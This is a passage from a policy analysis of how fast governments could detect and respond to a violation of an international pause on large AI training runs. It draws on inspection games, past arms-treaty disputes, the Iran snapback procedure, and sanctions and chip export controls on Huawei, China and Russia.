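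Lippitz and Strait counted a detection only if a response followed. If a government waits for an on-site inspection before it acts, they noted, the violator can refuse access, move the forbidden items or hide them. The inspection can therefore lower the chance of a response to a real violation, though it can also turn a weak suspicion into evidence strong enough to act on. Their model did not include timing, so a response in the final week counted as much as one in the first.

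Game-theoretic models of nuclear safeguards include the time it takes to detect a violation. The International Atomic Energy Agency tries to deter states from diverting nuclear material "by the risk of early detection". Under one of the two definitions of "early" in *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), the inspector tries to shorten the time between the start of a violation and its detection, and the facility's operator tries to lengthen it. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) analyses a sequential game of this kind. If the model assumes that a violation will occur, the best inspection plan depends only on technical quantities, such as the chance that an inspection detects a violation in progress. A model of deterrence also needs the payoffs, which are political and much harder to estimate.

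The second definition uses a critical time, the longest that inspectors can take to detect a violation if the agreement is to serve its purpose. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) examines when a fixed number of inspections can deter violations under such a deadline, both when violators can use what they learn as the inspections proceed and when they cannot. Suppose, for example, that a violation takes one calendar month, and inspectors visit in four randomly chosen months of the year and miss nothing. They have a one-in-three chance of catching the violation, which would be just enough to deter it with Gan's payoffs. But an operator who sees the inspectors come and go can wait until after the fourth visit and cheat without any risk. A training run of a few days or weeks would fit easily between inspections on known dates.

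Unlike many violations, a training run also yields most of its value at the end. *Recursive inspection games* covers a similar case, in which a violator might need a series of thefts of nuclear material to build a bomb and gets its largest reward for completing the series. Under the paper's assumptions about payoffs, the inspector's best strategy doesn't depend on how many thefts have already succeeded. This result carries over to AI only in part. Inspectors might be able to plan their visits without knowing how far a run had progressed, but the responding government still needs to know how much time is left.

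### Deterring a breakout and intercepting one

Monitoring that deters a rational violator can be far too weak to catch one that cheats anyway. In Gan's example, the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence lets 68 percent of breakouts succeed. To hold that share to 10 percent, the countries would need 0.19 findings a month (ln(10)/12), six times the deterrence minimum. This would cost each country 5.2, but cooperation is worth only 1.5 more to each than a race. The most monitoring they would accept at the start of the pause still lets about half of all breakouts succeed. For a 10 percent limit to be worthwhile, the cost of monitoring would have to fall by roughly 70 percent.

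In the model, even a timely finding leaves the forbidden program running, and the deadline for interrupting it is much tighter. In the opening case, the training run lasts 100 days and the fastest response takes 30, so the finding must come within the first 70 days. At 0.0319 findings a month, the chance of this is about 7 percent. For a 90 percent chance, monitoring would have to produce about one finding a month, roughly 30 times as many. The comparison is rough because Gan assumes a constant rate, while a large training run might give stronger signals than the months of research around it.

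Interception also has to work against governments that the threat did not deter. Some will have misjudged the chance of discovery, and others will value a breakout more than the responders assumed.

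## How long governments took to answer past treaty violations

In Gan's examples, the leader needs at most two months to respond to a finding. In past disputes over arms agreements, governments usually took years after the first evidence to impose any penalty on the violator. But some agreements set deadlines of hours or days. In 2025, three European governments restored UN sanctions on Iran within 30 days of starting a procedure agreed a decade earlier.

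### Inspections at 12 hours' notice

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a member that doubts another's compliance can ask it for an explanation, and the other member must answer within 10 days. The member can also ask through the Executive Council, a smaller body of members, which must forward the request and the answer within 24 hours of receiving each. If the doubt remains after 60 days, or sooner if the matter is urgent, the member can request a special session of all members. The article sets no deadline for a penalty.

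A member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council's members vote within 12 hours to block it. Neither the accusing state nor the accused state takes part in the decision.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets deadlines for these inspections. The inspected state must bring the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of the team's arrival and let it in within 108 hours of that arrival. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, and the final report is due 30 days after it ends.

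In the opening case, suppose a party requests such an inspection on day 30 and the team lands a day later. The inspectors would be inside the data centre by day 35 and finish by day 39. Their preliminary report, due three days after they return to base, would arrive around day 43, and their final report by day 69. A government that acted on the preliminary report would have 57 days of the training run left, compared with 31 if it waited for the final report.

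The rules would need to change for AI. Inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site, but a laboratory can send a model checkpoint over a network. To protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, the inspected state may also cover equipment and log off its computer systems, which AI inspectors would need to examine. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows whether a state with something to hide would keep to the timetable.

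### Sanctions that return unless the Council votes to stop them

Snapback was part of the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. Security Council resolution 2231 endorsed the deal and set the rules for restoring the sanctions. According to the United Nations (2025), a party to the deal could notify the Council of what it considered significant non-performance. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief.

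Normally, a permanent member can protect a violator by vetoing new sanctions. Under snapback, a veto could only block continued sanctions relief, so Russia and China could not use theirs to protect Iran. According to Skadden's *UN Iran Sanctions at Risk of 'Snapping Back'* (2025), the notifying state could still halt the process by reporting the issue resolved. This made the 30 days a period for bargaining.

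France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue sanctions relief, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions by six months also failed. According to the UN note quoted in SunStar's *Iran sanctions reactivated* (2025), the sanctions returned at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September. All six earlier resolutions, from 2006 to 2010, took effect again then.

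The Council could move this quickly partly because it had already drafted the sanctions. They included an arms embargo, a ban on uranium enrichment, asset freezes and trade restrictions (Nichols, 2025, *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme*).

Governments still disagreed over who could use snapback. Iran claimed that the three governments had skipped the deal's own dispute procedure, according to IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation*. The United States had tried to trigger snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Its ambassador argued in *The United States has an explicit right to initiate snapback* (Craft, 2020) that the resolution's text allowed this, but most of the Council disagreed and the sanctions did not return. A state that considers the trigger invalid can also refuse to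 enforce the sanctions, regardless of the Council's rules.

### Five disputes

The table covers five disputes over arms agreements. A costly response is one that took something from the violator or freed the responder from a limit it had been observing.

| Case | First evidence | Formal finding | First costly response | Time from evidence to response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk | Summer 1983 | January 1984: "almost certainly" a violation | May 1986: US stops observing earlier limits on strategic arms | Nearly 3 years | Soviet Union agrees to dismantle the radar, September 1989 |
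| North Korea's undeclared nuclear work | September 1992 | February 1993: inspectors' governing board demands access | December 2002: fuel deliveries stop over a further violation | 10 years | First nuclear test, October 2006 |
| Iran's undeclared nuclear work | August 2002 | September 2005 | December 2006: first UN sanctions | Over 4 years | 2015 deal; UN sanctions return in September 2025 |
| Syria's chemical attacks after joining the convention | April 2014 | August 2016 | January 2017: US sanctions on Syrian officials | Nearly 3 years | Attacks continue; Syria loses its treaty voting rights in April 2021 |
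| Russian missile banned by the INF Treaty | By 2013 | July 2014 | December 2017: US restricts exports to two Russian missile makers | About 4 years | US gives notice in February 2019; treaty ends in August |

Some formal findings are firmer than others. The Foreign Service Journal explains that US compliance reports add caveats such as "likely violation" when the data or the treaty's wording is unclear. A government may also be convinced of a violation long before it publishes a finding.

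### Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's periphery, facing outward, so that they could not guide a nationwide missile defence. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk was over 700 km from the nearest border. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) reports that its transmitter building was about 55 metres tall and that the Soviet government expected the Americans to find the radar and treat the violation as a technicality.

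US agencies agreed from the outset that the radar broke the treaty, but President Reagan waited until June 1985 to ask the Defense Department for possible responses. The measures he announced the following May responded to Soviet violations in general rather than to the radar specifically. In March 1987 he called compliance with past agreements an essential prerequisite for new ones, but nine months later he signed the INF Treaty, which banned ground-based intermediate-range missiles.

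The delay was largely a choice by the United States, which could wait safely. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, judge that the radar could not have contributed meaningfully to a defence of Soviet territory, so there was no military gain to offset. Washington kept demanding complete dismantlement, rejected several Soviet compromises, and succeeded after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and wanted further arms agreements. Koch and colleagues give some of the credit to American persistence but doubt it would have been enough without the change of government in Moscow.

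### The INF missile

The United States raised its concerns with Russia in 2013 and made them public the following year, but it did not formally name the missile it was concerned about until late 2017. It described the violation publicly a year later. The treaty's commission did not meet on the subject until late 2016. Podvig and Woolf believe that this secrecy made the dispute harder to resolve, because the two sides never agreed on the facts. The United States was probably protecting its intelligence sources, although it did show evidence to some NATO allies.

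The United States also had a reason to preserve the treaty. Acton (2014) argued in *How to Respond to Russia's INF Treaty Violation* that withdrawal would benefit Russia. Russia wanted the banned missiles and by press accounts had not yet deployed any, while the United States already had equivalent weapons at sea and on aircraft. He proposed giving Russia about six months to correct the violation and then testing airship-mounted radars in Eastern Europe to track cruise missiles. This would have reduced the benefit of cheating without ending the treaty.

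Russia later deployed the missile anyway. The United States could still tolerate the wait because, according to Acton, it did not need the weapons it was giving up. A state that has paused AI training would lose more by waiting if the violator's model gave the violator a real advantage.

Sometimes a government prefers not to confirm a violation. In 2007 Russia tested what was essentially an existing single-warhead missile with multiple warheads, which START would normally have prohibited. Podvig and Woolf report that the United States apparently decided not to object, although the missile let Russia deploy hundreds more warheads. The two sides agreed that a red box on the missile's container would distinguish it from the older type.

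### North Korea, Iran and Syria

In May 1992, North Korea declared 90 grams of plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). By September, inspectors had found discrepancies and asked to see two undeclared sites. After the agency's board demanded access the following February, North Korea gave the required three months' notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. One day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, North Korea agreed to suspend it in return for American security assurances.

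When the dispute escalated again in 1994, the United States found no option that was both effective and acceptable, according to Koch and colleagues. Few allies supported even economic sanctions, North Korea threatened to respond to sanctions with military force, and a war could have caused hundreds of thousands of casualties. North Korea eventually agreed to freeze its known plutonium facilities in exchange for fuel oil and two reactors. The IAEA never repeated its demand for a special inspection.

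The response was much faster in 2002. In October, North Korea privately admitted to enriching uranium, and by December the consortium supplying its fuel oil had suspended deliveries. The consortium's board consisted of the European Union, Japan, South Korea and the United States, so neither China nor Russia could block the decision. But China kept the Security Council from discussing whether North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 was legal. The Council imposed its first sanctions only after the missile tests of July 2006.

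Some of the early delay in Iran's case was due to diplomacy. An opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in August 2002, and the IAEA reported breaches of Iran's obligations in November 2003. The IAEA's board delayed a formal finding of non-compliance until September 2005 while France, Germany and the United Kingdom negotiated with Iran over suspending enrichment.

The same three governments later waited six years to use snapback. Iran openly exceeded the 2015 deal's limits from July 2019, so the violation needed little confirmation. The governments triggered the procedure only in August 2025, two months after Israeli and US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and less than two months before their right to use it expired. Even then, they were willing to extend that deadline in return for talks and access for inspectors. The procedure then took 30 days, as scheduled, but this time limit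 did not make the governments start it sooner.

The Syrian case shows how an investigator's mandate can delay a finding. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and reports of chlorine attacks followed in April 2014. The convention's inspectors could establish whether an attack had happened but had no authority to name the attacker. The Security Council created a joint investigation with that power in August 2015, and the investigators blamed the Syrian government a year later. Russia and China vetoed UN sanctions in February 2017. When sarin killed dozens of people that April, the United States struck a Syrian airbase within three days, without waiting for international investigators to report.

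### Which delays governments could have avoided

Some of the delay was spent waiting for evidence that nobody could have obtained sooner. Many officials and observers doubted that North Korea had more than a rudimentary enrichment program until 2010, when it showed a visiting American scientist a plant with 2,000 centrifuges. Inspectors also need time to travel, gain entry and take samples. The INF Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, which the United States could not shorten without breaking the treaty itself.

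Responders could not control vetoes once a dispute had begun. But negotiators can write rules that stop a veto from protecting the violator if they do so before a violation occurs, as they did with snapback. Similarly, in Syria, an investigator with authority to name the attacker from the start could have saved more than a year.

Most of the other long delays were choices. The United States could have named the Russian missile and called the treaty commission earlier, and the Europeans could have started snapback in 2020. They waited for reasons such as protecting sources or preserving an agreement, and a quicker response might have had a worse outcome.

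Disputes over evidence are harder to classify because outsiders have difficulty telling real doubt from reluctance to act. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxic weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts writes that the administration's failure to convince many friendly governments damaged its credibility in later disputes, and that some governments find it more convenient to question American evidence than to act on it.

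Even when a government is certain of a violation, its response may be weak. Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. The United States revoked inspectors' visas and stopped sharing some missile data. In *Next Steps in Arms Control?*, Dodge (2025) considers these steps too weak to have mattered to Moscow. Dodge, a critic of arms control, would have preferred measures that hurt Russia's war effort in Ukraine.

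Koch and colleagues conclude from their four cases that agreements between two parties are easier to enforce, because the only success, Krasnoyarsk, was also the only purely bilateral case. The INF missile dispute is a counterexample, since it was essentially between Washington and Moscow and ended with the treaty's collapse.

### How far the record applies to AI

In the opening case, the training run ends 70 days after the first evidence appears. Governments did not penalize the violator that quickly in any of the five disputes in the table. If they took as long to respond to an AI violation, the laboratory could finish the prohibited model and train several more.

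The sample probably exaggerates the usual delay. These cases are well known because they were hard to resolve, while treaty commissions settled many technical questions without a crisis. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that their own sample, which includes only violations, may be skewed, but say that arms agreements nobody violated are rare. Long disputes may still be the right comparison for a government that knowingly backs a prohibited training run, since it is unlikely to stop just because it is asked for clarification.

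A more important difference is that most past violations developed slowly. The Krasnoyarsk radar was still unfinished when the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it, and North Korea tested its first bomb 14 years after inspectors found the discrepancies. Podvig and Woolf point out that US–Russian treaties are normally designed to survive a significant violation and leave time for a response. The ABM Treaty's negotiators restricted large radars because they took longer to build than any other part of a national missile defence. An AI agreement could similarly restrict the construction of large data centres, but this would give little warning of a training run on chips already installed.

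Governments might move much faster if they believed they had only weeks. The United States and North Korea reached their 1993 agreement on the last day before North Korea's withdrawal took effect, and the Europeans triggered snapback shortly before they lost the right to use it. The three-day decision to strike Syria also suggests that a government can act quickly when it is convinced and needs nobody's consent. However, the deadlines in 1993 and 2025 were public, whereas responders to an AI violation would have to guess when the training run will end. A fast response can also be weak. North Korea received assurances in the 1993 agreement and went on obstructing inspectors for another year.

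The fastest formal procedures depended on rules that governments had accepted before the dispute. Challenge inspections and snapback proceed unless enough states vote to stop them, so disagreement doesn't cause delay. Koch and colleagues recommend that governments identify likely violations and decide on responses in advance, though they expect governments to be reluctant, for political reasons, to be seen preparing for cheating. An AI agreement could list sanctions that take effect unless enough parties vote to stop them. If a violation were confirmed on day 40 and a party triggered a 30-day procedure that day, the sanctions would have legal force on day 70, leaving 30 days for them to affect the run.

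## How long sanctions and export controls take to hurt a technology program

If the sanctions that take legal force on day 70 only ban chip sales to the violator, they will hardly affect the run in the opening case, because the laboratory already has its chips. Such a ban mostly limits what the violator can do in later years.

### Installed chips and new supply

Suppose 9 percent of a laboratory's chips fail each year and it can't replace any of them. This roughly matches the 100,000 hours between failures that *FFTrainer* gives for a single GPU. It is a pessimistic assumption, because operators can fix many failures with a restart. After t years, the share of chips still working is

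share left = (1 − 0.09)^t

A 90-day run lasts about a quarter of a year, so 97.7 percent of the chips still work on its last day. The average loss over the run is about half of the final 2.3 percent, so the laboratory finishes about a day late. In the opening case, with a ban that starts on day 70, the laboratory would lose about 23 chips and finish about three hours late.

The loss could be larger if each broken chip put a whole server out of use, because H100 servers usually hold eight chips. If technicians never moved working chips between servers, about a sixth of the servers would be idle after 90 days and the run would take about ten days longer. Most laboratories would avoid this by keeping spares or taking chips from other projects.

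The table compares a violator under a ban with a rival that can still buy chips. They start with equal computing capacity, and the rival's capacity doubles every six months, the growth rate in Gan's model.

| Time since the ban | Violator's chips still working | Rival's capacity (start = 1) | Violator's capacity as a share of the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 98% | 1.3 | 78% |
| 90 days | 98% | 1.4 | 69% |
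| 1 year | 91% | 4 | 23% |
| 2 years | 83% | 16 | 5% |

The violator falls behind almost entirely because it can't buy new chips. According to *The Compute Coalition*, a study of data-centre economics by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), companies usually replace chips and servers every three to six years. They do this largely because newer equipment is more productive, so a country under a ban could keep its old chips running for longer.

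A ban has a much faster effect on a data centre that is still waiting for its chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large project takes about 24 months from approval to operation in the United States and 42 in Germany, and the chips typically arrive near the end. A government that blocked delivery in the last month could leave the violator with an empty building, but a ban imposed a month later, after the chips had arrived, would achieve very little.

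A country that makes its own AI chips still depends on imported machines, spare parts and service engineers. Banning these takes longer to work than banning chips, because factories can keep producing with the machines they have. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American AI company Anthropic, says that China has no access to the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and can't mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic also wants governments to restrict servicing of the older lithography machines that China already owns. That would reduce output gradually as machines broke down, but wouldn't affect chips already made.

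### What the sanctions statistics measure

Sanctions could also work by persuading the violator's government to stop the run itself, which it could do in a day. *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy* (Nooruddin, 2002) describes the dataset that most early studies used to measure how often sanctions change a government's policy. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, who compiled it, counted a case as a success if the sanctioning government achieved some or all of its stated goals. Robert Pape re-examined their 40 successes and accepted only five. He argued that direct or indirect use of force had settled 18 of the others.

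*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers both threatened and imposed sanctions. The Global Sanctions Data Base is larger but omits threats. *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) introduces its latest version, which has 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. The New York Times (2022) reported success rates from an earlier version.

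| Data | Definition of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, 115 cases | Some or all goals achieved | About a third |
| Pape's recount of the same cases | Target clearly conceded because of sanctions | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues, 1,412 cases | Target gives in partly or fully | 27% of all cases, 37.5% of those with a known outcome |
| Morgan and colleagues, same cases | As above, or a negotiated settlement | 41% of all cases, 56% of those with a known outcome |
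| Global Sanctions Data Base | Stated goal fully achieved | About 35% of goals |
| Global Sanctions Data Base | Stated goal at least partly achieved | About half of goals |

Estimates of how often sanctions succeed vary mostly because their definitions of success differ. The higher figures from Morgan and colleagues include negotiated settlements as successes, but if the violator agreed to talks and finished its model during them, the responders would have failed.

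In the same data, cases with a known end lasted 2.43 years on average. About half ended within a year and three quarters within 2.7 years. A case also counted as ended when the sanctioning government gave up, so these durations don't measure the time to a concession. They were counted from the threat, if there was one, and the average leaves out sanctions that were still in force. Trade disputes, 48 percent of the cases, may also be easier to settle than disputes over weapons. In the older dataset, which concentrated on prominent sanctions, the mean was 6.4 years. Both averages suggest that a concession within 60 days is unlikely.

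Threats of sanctions can work sooner than sanctions themselves. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argued that a country that would rather concede than endure sanctions should concede before they begin, so most successes should come at the threat stage. In the data of Morgan and colleagues, 262 of 576 successes (45 percent) came at that stage, short of the majority Drezner expected. *Replication Data for: Success of Economic Sanctions Threats*, which accompanies a later analysis, reports that threats work much better when sanctions would cost the target more.

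The countries that are easiest to persuade give in before sanctions are imposed, so the sanctions that governments do impose fall mainly on stubborn countries. This selection problem makes it hard to measure how well imposed sanctions work. Nooruddin tested for it in American sanctions since 1945, using a model that jointly estimated whether Washington imposed sanctions and whether they succeeded. The unmeasured factors behind the two had a correlation of −0.85, meaning that those that made Washington more likely to impose sanctions also tended to make the sanctions less likely to succeed.

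An AI agreement that listed penalties in advance would probably have the same effect. The penalties would deter some governments, but these successes would be hard to count because no violation would occur. A government that started a prohibited run anyway would be one of the stubborn ones, so its chance of giving in afterwards is probably below the averages in the table.

The evidence on whether sanctions work better when countries impose them together is mixed. By the strict definition, 51 percent of multilateral sanctions in Morgan and colleagues' data succeeded, against 31 percent of unilateral ones. But when Nooruddin repeated the standard analysis on the older data, cooperation with the United States was associated with less success, perhaps because the United States looks for partners when it expects the target to resist. Countries also have a practical reason to cooperate on AI chips,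 because the companies that make the chips and the machines used to produce them are spread across the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

### Three dates for each ban

Studies of whether sanctions change a government's mind provide little evidence of how quickly a supply ban damages a program that continues. Measuring that delay requires three dates: when the rule took effect, when supply fell, and when the program was damaged. The first is easy to find in official records. The other two can be years later, and they are hard to establish in two of the following three cases.

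| Case | First rule | Supply fell | Harm to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | May 2019 | September 2020 | 2021: revenue falls by 29% |
| AI chips for China | October 2022 | Late 2023, with many leaks | No clear date; laboratories report a shortage of computing power |
| Technology for Russia | February 2022 | 2022–2023: lower trade with sanctioning countries | Trade data give no date |

### Huawei

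In May 2019 the United States placed Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, on its Entity List. American companies then needed a licence to sell to it. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Huawei's main supplier of advanced chips, could still make chips to Huawei's designs because they contained too little American content for the rule to apply. Temporary licences also let some American companies keep supporting Huawei's existing networks and phones.

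In May 2020, the United States extended the rule to chips made abroad with American tools. It allowed 120 days to deliver chips already in production, so TSMC did not stop supplying Huawei until mid-September 2020, 16 months after Huawei was listed. Huawei used the time to build up its stocks.

Huawei's revenue grew in 2019 and 2020, then fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021. Revenue from phones and other consumer devices halved that year. Part of the decline came from the sale of Honor, Huawei's cheaper phone brand, in November 2020, but Huawei sold Honor because it could no longer get enough chips for it. The damage therefore followed the supply cut within months, and most of the earlier delay came from gaps in the first rule.

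In August 2023, 35 months after the supply cut, Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. SMIC's process was less advanced than the one TSMC had used for Huawei in 2020. The ban had set Huawei back several years but had not driven it out of the market.

A chip ban hurts a phone maker faster than it would hurt an AI laboratory. Huawei needed a new processor for every phone it sold, so production fell as stocks ran down. A laboratory can use the same chips for one training run after another. Even a ban without loopholes could therefore take longer to hurt an AI program than the ban on Huawei took to hurt the company.

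### Chip controls on China from 2022 to 2026

The US first restricted AI chip exports to China on 7 October 2022, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. The rule stopped sales of Nvidia's best AI chips, including the H100, and of some chipmaking equipment. Nvidia then sold China modified versions, including the H800, which had slower links to other chips than the H100 but performed AI calculations at about the same speed. As a result, for about a year the rule hardly reduced the computing power that Chinese companies could buy.

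The United States also banned these versions in October 2023. The revised chip rule was due to take effect on 16 November (National Law Review, 2023), which would have given buyers a month to stock up. But Nvidia disclosed in late October that the government had applied the rule to its main products immediately.

Chinese companies could keep using the chips they already had after export controls barred further sales. In 2024 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a type of chip that Nvidia had been barred from selling to China since 2023. DeepSeek completed the main stage of training in less than two months. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, the run took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit in the opening case.

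Later rules did not steadily tighten the controls:

- The December 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment.
- In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) recounts.
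- In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for a year a rule that extended controls to affiliates of listed companies. The suspension was part of a trade truce in which China suspended new controls on rare earths.
- In January 2026 the bureau stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it decides case by case, and exports of a chip to China can't exceed half the number shipped to American customers.
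- In November 2026 it restricted remote use of advanced chips. A data centre anywhere in the world that provides a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies now needs a licence for the chips it uses, and exporters need licences to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

The November rule came more than four years after the first controls. Until then, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they couldn't buy. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology*, describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in South-East Asian data centres to Chinese customers. US officials also suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Weak enforcement may have been part of the problem. *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) mentions reports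 that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling.

Smuggling would matter even more in the opening case, because the prohibited run uses only 3,000 chips, which fit into 375 servers. A smuggling operation too small to affect a national AI industry could supply all of them.

### Two readings of the Chinese evidence

Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and argues that the gap in computing power is widening. It cites an analysis of company plans under which Huawei would produce 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also reports that executives of leading Chinese laboratories name scarce computing power as a main constraint and blame export controls for the scarcity. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and wants stricter controls, so it has an interest in concluding that the controls work, but the executives' complaints are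 harder to dismiss.

The other reading is that the controls came late, had loopholes, and encouraged Chinese companies to replace American chips with domestic ones. The year of H800 sales, the rented data centres and Huawei's return in 2023 all support this reading. Anthropic itself estimates that the best American models are only "at least several months" ahead of the Chinese ones. It attributes the small gap to Chinese talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

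These readings conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns chips and the other concerns what laboratories achieved with them. Huawei's output is also only part of China's new supply, which includes chips from other Chinese manufacturers, licensed imports, smuggled chips and rented capacity. Chinese laboratories can also use chips that were already installed. China could therefore fall far behind in chip production while its laboratories keep training competitive models.

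The dispute over substitution is harder to settle because nobody can observe how much China would have invested, or how good its models would be, if the United States had kept selling it chips. Anthropic points out that China's large investments in chipmaking began years before the controls, which shows that Beijing wanted its own industry anyway. But a ban may still have brought domestic manufacturers customers who would have preferred Nvidia.

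The Chinese case shows how long it takes to close the gaps in a ban when the target can adapt to each rule. A ban imposed for violating an AI agreement would start from the latest rules, so it could avoid some of these gaps.

### Russia

The United States imposed export controls on Russia on 24 February 2022, the day of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The controls covered chips, computers, telecommunications equipment and other technology, including many goods made abroad with American tools. There was almost no delay because the United States and its allies had prepared the measures over the preceding months.

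Yalcin and colleagues estimated that the 2022 and 2023 sanctions reduced Russia's trade with the countries that imposed them by about 24 percent relative to its trade with other countries, a smaller effect than the number of sanctions might suggest. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from their economic size and the costs of trading. American and Canadian sanctions had the strongest effect, and British and Japanese sanctions had the weakest.

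Russia's trade with China, India and Turkey grew by more than the model predicts from diversion alone. Sanctions researchers call a country that helps the target in this way a "black knight". Yalcin and colleagues think the gains from easier trade with these three countries may have outweighed Russia's losses from the sanctions, though they urge caution about their estimates.

The 24 percent figure covers imports and exports of all goods, so it doesn't measure how many chips Russia lost. The annual data also can't show whether supply fell within weeks or only after stocks ran out. In any case, Russia's weapons programs differ from a training run. Weapons factories need new chips for every missile, so a lasting shortage would reduce production. But many weapons use common chips that a wide range of traders can supply, while only a few companies make advanced AI chips.

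### The run under way and the run after it

A supply ban can keep a training run from getting faster. Suppose the laboratory in the opening case has ordered another 3,000 chips for delivery on day 60. With twice as many chips, the remaining 40 days of training would take 20, and the model would be ready on day 80. Blocking the delivery would leave 20 more days for another response to stop the run. The ban would have to take effect before the delivery, within 20 days of confirmation. Governments acted fast enough in February 2022 because they had prepared, but a 30-day procedure would be too slow.

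Chips that the violator rents abroad are easier to cut off, because the owner can stop the service. Under the November 2026 rule, chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need new authorisation if the operator starts using them for restricted customers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). But the rule gives data centres that already served such customers 90 days to obtain a licence. In the opening case, that grace period would end a month after the model was finished.

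The rule also allows training runs below its threshold, which is equivalent to about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The chip's rated speed confirms this figure. At 40 percent utilisation, 750 H100s would exceed the treaty limit of 10²⁴ FLOP after about 39 days. The US rule has a different purpose, but an AI agreement that copied its threshold would allow violations. Services that need continuous deliveries or permissions, such as the chip-design software the United States withheld from China for several weeks in 2025, can stop much faster than a halt in hardware supplies can hurt a laboratory.

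A chip ban affects the next run more than the current one, especially if the violator wants a larger model. Without new chips, the laboratory in the opening case would need more than three years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which 30,000 chips could finish in 100 days. But repeating its original run a year later would take only about 11 days longer than the first time. If algorithms kept improving at the threefold yearly rate that Epoch AI estimates, the repeated run would produce a model that would have needed about three times as much computation a year earlier, so the violator would still make some progress under the ban.

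To hold back that later run, the responders would have to keep the ban in place for years while the violator looked for smugglers, foreign data centres and domestic suppliers, and not lift it in exchange for something else. The United States loosened its controls on China twice between November 2025 and January 2026, and a violator that expected the same could keep training on its old chips until the ban ended.

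## How fast cloud services, software and training runs have been shut off

If the laboratory in the opening case rented its 3,000 chips abroad, the provider could stop the run within minutes by closing the account. Suppliers have taken from a few hours to several months to decide on a cut-off and carry it out, and this step would account for nearly all of the delay.

| Case | Trigger | Time until the service stopped | Restored |
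|---|---|---|---|
| Two Anthropic models | US order, 12 June 2026 | Under 7 hours | Fully after 19 days |
| Chip-design software for China | US order, 29 May 2025 | About a day | Ban lifted after 34 days |
| Nayara Energy's Microsoft accounts | EU sanctions, 18 July 2025 | About 4 days (10 by some reports) | 30 July 2025 |
| Microsoft services for an Israeli military unit | Press report, 6 August 2025 | 50 days | None announced |
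| Rented AI chips for Chinese companies | US rule, 16 November 2026 | Up to 93 days for existing services | Rule still in force in December |

### Software and online services

The fastest shutoff involved finished AI models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Montti (2026) had reported the suspension by 12:12 a.m. the next day in *Government Order Shuts Down Fable 5 Despite Anthropic's Objections*.

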